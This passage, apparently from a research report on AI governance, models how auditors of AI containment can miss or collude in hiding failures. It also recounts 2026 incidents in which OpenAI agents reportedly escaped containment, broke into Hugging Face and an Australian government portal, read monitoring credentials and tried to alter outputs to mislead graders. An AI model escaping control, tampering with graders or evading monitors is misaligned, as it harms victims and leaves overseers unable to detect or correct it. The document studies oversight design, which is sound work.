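| Internal team, different technology, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
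| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow from assumed values and don't describe the performance of real auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, for example, that 90 per cent of the misses by an AI auditor using the same model have a common cause, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Together these assumptions give the 5.9 per cent in the first row. Other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

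The zeros are more robust because they come from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of the last two faults, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator would have nothing to find.

The comparison between the second and third rows could mislead a principal worried about bribery. An internal team with different technology does much better than an outside firm using the same model, but only because the team is assumed to report 60 per cent of its findings whatever the operator wants. An operator determined to hide a failure could order its own team to report nothing.

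The protocol's fourth fault is also limited to AI agents that coordinate with each other, so it doesn't cover collusion between an operator and an auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the people and firms in control don't collude outside the relationships being graded. Even an audit with the top grade of 3 on every scale could therefore fail if the operator bribed the auditor.

### Why similar auditors stop adding protection

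Duplicate systems can fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of a program, each written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a standard engineering model of this problem. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes every auditor miss a fault. If that doesn't happen, each auditor misses it independently with probability m. The probability that all k auditors miss it is

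γ + (1 − γ)mᵏ.

Adding auditors makes the second term smaller but doesn't change γ. If the auditors share several components that can each cause a common failure, γ is the probability that at least one of them does, which is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each one doesn't. For two components with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, γ = 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or about 0.049.

To estimate γ for AI auditors, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a study by Guneet Kohli of nine AI models that judged other models' output. The nine came from seven model families, but their errors overlapped so much that they were equivalent to only about two independent votes. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges. If each auditor misses one fault in ten, γ is at most 0.046 and m is about 0.056. The table shows how often all the auditors would miss the same fault.

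| Number of auditors | Independent errors | Common-cause formula | Some faults are just harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

In the common-cause formula, going from three auditors to nine reduces the risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The last column comes from a different model, in which the auditors have no shared defect but find the same faults difficult. This model fits the same data on pairs of auditors, but in it, adding auditors keeps reducing the risk. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three auditors to tell which model is closer to the truth. Kohli studied judges of AI output, and the errors of auditors looking for containment failures might overlap more or less than those judges' errors did.

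The formula can describe shared dishonesty as well as shared mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that every available auditor depends on the operator's goodwill and will stay silent to keep it. Otherwise, each auditor independently has a 10 per cent chance of staying silent. The chance that nobody speaks up is then 14.5 per cent with one auditor, about 6 per cent with two and about 5 per cent with five. After hiring two, the principal would gain more by finding an auditor who doesn't depend on the operator than by adding more who do.

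In its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, METR remarked that the AI models used to analyse the incident were credulous, or too ready to believe what they read. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had supplied these models. If several audit teams gave the same transcripts to similarly credulous models, they could all accept the same false explanation. METR's remark doesn't establish how often this happens, and people can correct such errors by rereading the important transcripts themselves.

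A second auditor who misses the same failures as the first can make certificates slightly less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems have a hidden failure. The first auditor misses ten of these and certifies them along with the 900 sound systems, so 1.10 per cent of the certified systems have a hidden failure. If the second auditor misses the same ten and wrongly rejects 45 sound systems, the figure rises to 1.16 per cent.

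Using a different AI model doesn't help if both auditors receive the same incomplete data. Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn found this kind of gap in the firm's records of public web addresses. He excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the response, and for 74 of them it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Two auditors working from such a record could agree and both miss whatever came after the cut-off.

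## What can be detected if the auditor never cooperates?

If the auditor certifies containment whatever happened, the principal can detect a hidden failure only from evidence outside the audit. The principal's chances of detecting one depend on how much that evidence differs between a hidden failure and no failure. If it doesn't differ, no method of analysis will help. In 2026, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, but an Australian government agency learned of another only when OpenAI emailed it 84 days later.

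### Why some hidden failures are undetectable

Let x be everything outsiders observe over some period, including the auditor's certificate, victims' complaints and news reports. P₀(x) is the probability of observing x if no containment failure happened. P₁(x) is the probability of observing x if one happened and the operator and auditor hid it.

A test is any rule for deciding when to raise an alarm. Let T(x) be the probability that the test raises an alarm after x, so T(x) lies between 0 and 1. Then, adding over every possible x,

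detection rate = Σ P₁(x)T(x)

false-alarm rate = Σ P₀(x)T(x).

If P₁(x) = P₀(x) for every x, the two sums are identical, so any test raises an alarm just as often when nothing has happened as when there is a hidden failure. The principal could catch every hidden failure only by accusing every operator.

If the distributions differ, the gap between the two rates is Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)]T(x). This gap is largest when the test always raises an alarm if P₁(x) is greater than P₀(x), and never does otherwise. For any test, therefore,

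detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ Σ max(P₁(x) − P₀(x), 0).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no observation could come from both.

A certificate that the auditor would have signed anyway adds nothing to this distance. Better software for analysing the same evidence doesn't increase it either, so the principal has to observe something new. Adding several weak sources may not be enough, because if they are independent, their combined distance is at most the sum of their separate distances.

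### A year of weak evidence

As an example with invented figures, suppose outside traces, such as a complaint or an odd entry in another company's log, appear in 3 per cent of months after a hidden failure and in 0.5 per cent of clean months. The total variation distance between the two cases is then only 0.025 for a single month.

If the months are independent, the probability of at least one trace in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent, after a hidden failure. For a clean operator it is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6 per cent. The gap of 25 percentage points is the total variation distance for the year, so no other test based on these traces could have a larger gap.

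A trace is still weak grounds for an accusation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operators are hiding a failure. In a year, about 31 of those 100 will leave a trace, but so will about 53 of the 900 clean operators. A trace therefore raises the probability that an operator is hiding a failure from 10 per cent to only 37 per cent. A year without a trace lowers it from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

The principal could wait for a second trace or watch longer. The last column of the table again assumes that one operator in ten is hiding a failure.

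| When the principal raises an alarm | Hidden failures detected | Clean operators accused | Chance that an accused operator is hiding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace or more in a year | 31% | 5.8% | 37% |
| Two or more in a year | 4.9% | 0.2% | 77% |
| One or more in five years | 84% | 26% | 26% |
| Two or more in five years | 54% | 3.7% | 62% |

Watching for five years helps a lot in this example because new traces keep appearing at the same rate. After a single escape, most traces would probably appear early, and companies would delete many of the logs within five years. The months also may not be independent, because an operator with careless security staff or hostile former employees could attract suspicion every month without hiding a containment failure.

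The principal must also turn a trace into proof before it can impose the penalties in the running example. If it investigates every trace and proves half of the real failures, the probability of exposure within a year is about 0.153, just above the 0.15 needed to make collusion unprofitable when the reward is 4. If it proves only a third, the probability is about 0.10, which is too low. If it imposed the combined penalty of 40 without proof, a clean operator and its auditor would lose an average of 2.3 a year.

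### Where outside evidence comes from

Victims have their own records and usually little reason to protect the operator. They may be able to establish that someone broke in, when, and what the intruder took, but not who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes analysing more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion, but the company still didn't know which AI model was behind them.

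A victim may also prefer to keep an intrusion quiet. After OpenAI told Australia's Medicare agency about a breach, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise it without mutual agreement, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government later announced the breach, but a company embarrassed by its poor security might accept money to stay silent.

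Network and cloud providers can hold records that neither the operator nor the victim has. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13 by combining the company's own logs with the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated workspace for running programs.

But a provider may not notice an intruder who stays within one customer's account. The agents used an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs' cloud platform. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Providers may also refuse to share a customer's records without a legal order. If the operator owns the network and computers its AI system uses, there may be no outside provider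 to ask.

Payment records can reveal purchases by an AI system or a transfer from the operator to the auditor. They would probably have revealed little about the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents relied heavily on login credentials exposed online and on publicly available services. A bribe may be recorded as an ordinary consulting fee, and if the operator renews the auditor's contract in return for silence, the payments can be the same as for an honest renewal.

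Of these sources, only leaks are likely to directly expose an agreement between the operator and auditor. But everyone who knows may stay silent together, as the earlier calculations about insiders showed. People can also leak only what they have noticed and understood. OpenAI's staff saw parts of its agents' unauthorised activity weeks before the company recognised how serious it was.

Outsiders can also query a deployed model to learn how it tends to behave, such as whether it tries to get around restrictions. But such a test doesn't show whether the model escaped last March, and the model that did escape may not be the deployed one. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased internal model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned about that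 model by querying ChatGPT.

The same model can behave differently under different conditions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan says the safety tests that companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how they have actually used it. A reassuring result from the public version is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside the company.

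### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The 2026 incidents give some evidence of how containment failures become known. They aren't evidence of auditor collusion, because no auditor was hiding them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
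| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert; responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week |
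| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity, but also said that its own security team had discovered it. According to the later technical report, the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. At first, nothing connected that alert to Hugging Face.

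The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an outside account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face might therefore have identified OpenAI on its own, though it hadn't publicly named anyone by July 16. A server name alone might not have shown whether an AI system, an employee or another intruder was responsible. If OpenAI had denied involvement and destroyed its records, proving what happened would have been much harder.

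OpenAI's staff had evidence much earlier than Hugging Face did, but they didn't connect it. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise the significance of the agents' communication in early July. It also acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

On May 26, before the July intrusion, OpenAI agents working on an unrelated task used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected. Requests made with a real user's credentials can look like ordinary use, so a victim may have records of a containment failure but no reason to investigate them.

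### The delay in the Medicare case

The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light, although the agent had entered a government portal. The agent got in during the early hours of June 19, Australian time, according to the documents described by Information Age. The portal published health spending statistics, and the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

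OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It didn't notify the agency, Services Australia, until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office found out on September 19, and the public heard about it later that month.

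Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports a gap of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email to the agency. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find and record the incident, then another four to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

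The documents don't show whether four weeks was necessary. But the agency was able to confirm the vulnerability within five days of the email, even though the message waited in an inbox and staff didn't start checking it until after a weekend. OpenAI could probably have sent a useful warning before it finished investigating.

Australian security agencies didn't discover the access before OpenAI disclosed it, so Australia might still not know about it if OpenAI had stayed silent. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, which gives a later date for the breach, reports that a government inquiry would examine why the agencies hadn't discovered it.

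The two cases suggest that the chance of outside detection depends heavily on the victim. Hugging Face used AI to sort through security alerts and had a production system to defend, while Services Australia had a public statistics website that the agent visited once, as far as the available evidence shows.

These cases can't provide an estimate of q either, because they include only failures that a victim noticed or the operator disclosed.

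### Failures that stay inside the operator's systems

A containment failure may have no outside victim. If an AI system reads files without permission or switches off a monitoring tool, but never contacts an outside system, no victim or provider will have a record of it.

OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm on July 19, and the details became public when OpenAI released its technical report in August. An outsider watching only Hugging Face's systems would have missed much of this activity.

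Even when an internal failure has an effect that outsiders can see, that effect may look innocent. On July 6, after its agents had compromised an internal software service, OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Such reports are routine, so unless the sender explains how it found the flaw, the recipient has little reason to suspect that an AI system has already exploited it.

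In the numerical example, suppose a failure stays inside the operator's systems and traces appear in 0.5 per cent of months whether or not it happened. Over a year, the principal would raise an alarm for about 6 per cent of operators hiding a failure and 6 per cent of clean ones. An alarm would therefore leave the principal's suspicion unchanged at 10 per cent.

### What compulsory access would change

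Compulsory access lets the principal examine evidence that would otherwise stay inside the operator's systems. With that evidence, the principal may be able to tell whether the operator is hiding a failure, even without the auditor's cooperation. But the principal needs the power to compel access before an outside victim complains, or it will still miss most internal failures.

In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in the Hugging Face case, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios. OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility more than a month earlier. A subpoena can help investigators check an operator's account, but they first need a reason to send one.

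A regulator could inspect operators at random or inspect those that have already left an outside trace. Suppose inspections find a hidden failure at half of the operators that have one and wrongly report one at 2 per cent of clean operators. The table compares the two approaches for the 1,000 operators in the earlier example, 100 of which have a hidden failure.

| Whom the regulator inspects | Inspections | Hidden failures found | Clean operators wrongly accused | Chance that an accusation is correct |
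|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in five, at random | 200 | 10 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Every operator with an outside trace | 83 | 15 | 1.1 | 94% |

A regulator finds more failures with fewer inspections when it follows up traces that failures leave outside the operator's systems. But an operator whose failures stay inside its own systems can then expect no more inspections than a clean operator, so the regulator also needs some random inspections.

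Surprise matters because evidence of a past failure is easy to remove. If advance notice lets operators hide the evidence in four cases out of five, an inspection's chance of detecting a hidden failure falls from 50 per cent to 10. The 83 targeted inspections would then find about three hidden failures instead of fifteen. A regulator could still announce routine visits when the company needs to prepare, while reserving the right to demand particular records immediately.

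The records also have to still exist when the inspector arrives. OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days might never have found it. Keeping records longer would help inspectors too, but it costs money and can put sensitive information at risk.

An operator can destroy evidence without meaning to hide anything. While responding to the July incident, OpenAI erased and reinstalled compromised machines and began completely rebuilding one group of computers. Hugging Face also rebuilt its affected machines. These are sensible ways to remove an intruder, but they can also remove traces of what the intruder did. A duty to preserve evidence could require the operator to copy the affected systems before erasing or rebuilding them, and to give a copy to someone it doesn't control.

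An inspector with full access could still miss the failure. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had more than a million message board entries to consider, and according to Gioino, Chan described the AI tools they used to analyse the evidence as "super, super unreliable". The 50 per cent success rate in the example may therefore be too high, especially for an inspector who doesn't know where to look.

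The agents themselves may interfere with records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to mislead automated graders. The company says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. To check that claim, an inspector would need to compare several records, and would still miss any event that the operator had kept out of all of them.

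Access should also cover internal models and the conditions under which the operator ran them. The METR and Redwood team could not use the unreleased model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. With access, they could have tested whether it would behave similarly again. Such a test might expose an operator's false explanation of a known incident, but it couldn't replace the records of what happened.

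Mandatory reporting deals with a different problem. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose breaches by their agents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report them. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* says the government plans to make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and enforce significant penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

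A reporting duty might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the eight weeks before that discovery. The regulator would still have to find unreported failures itself.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they expect a report to trigger punishment or an unnecessary shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a company may know about a defect that customers and regulators can't observe. He argues for incentives to disclose problems and credible consequences for companies that fail to act. Buie-Moltz reports both views in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

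Those consequences are credible only if the operator believes an inspector might find a hidden failure. Compulsory access for inspectors can create that belief even when the failure harms no one outside the operator.
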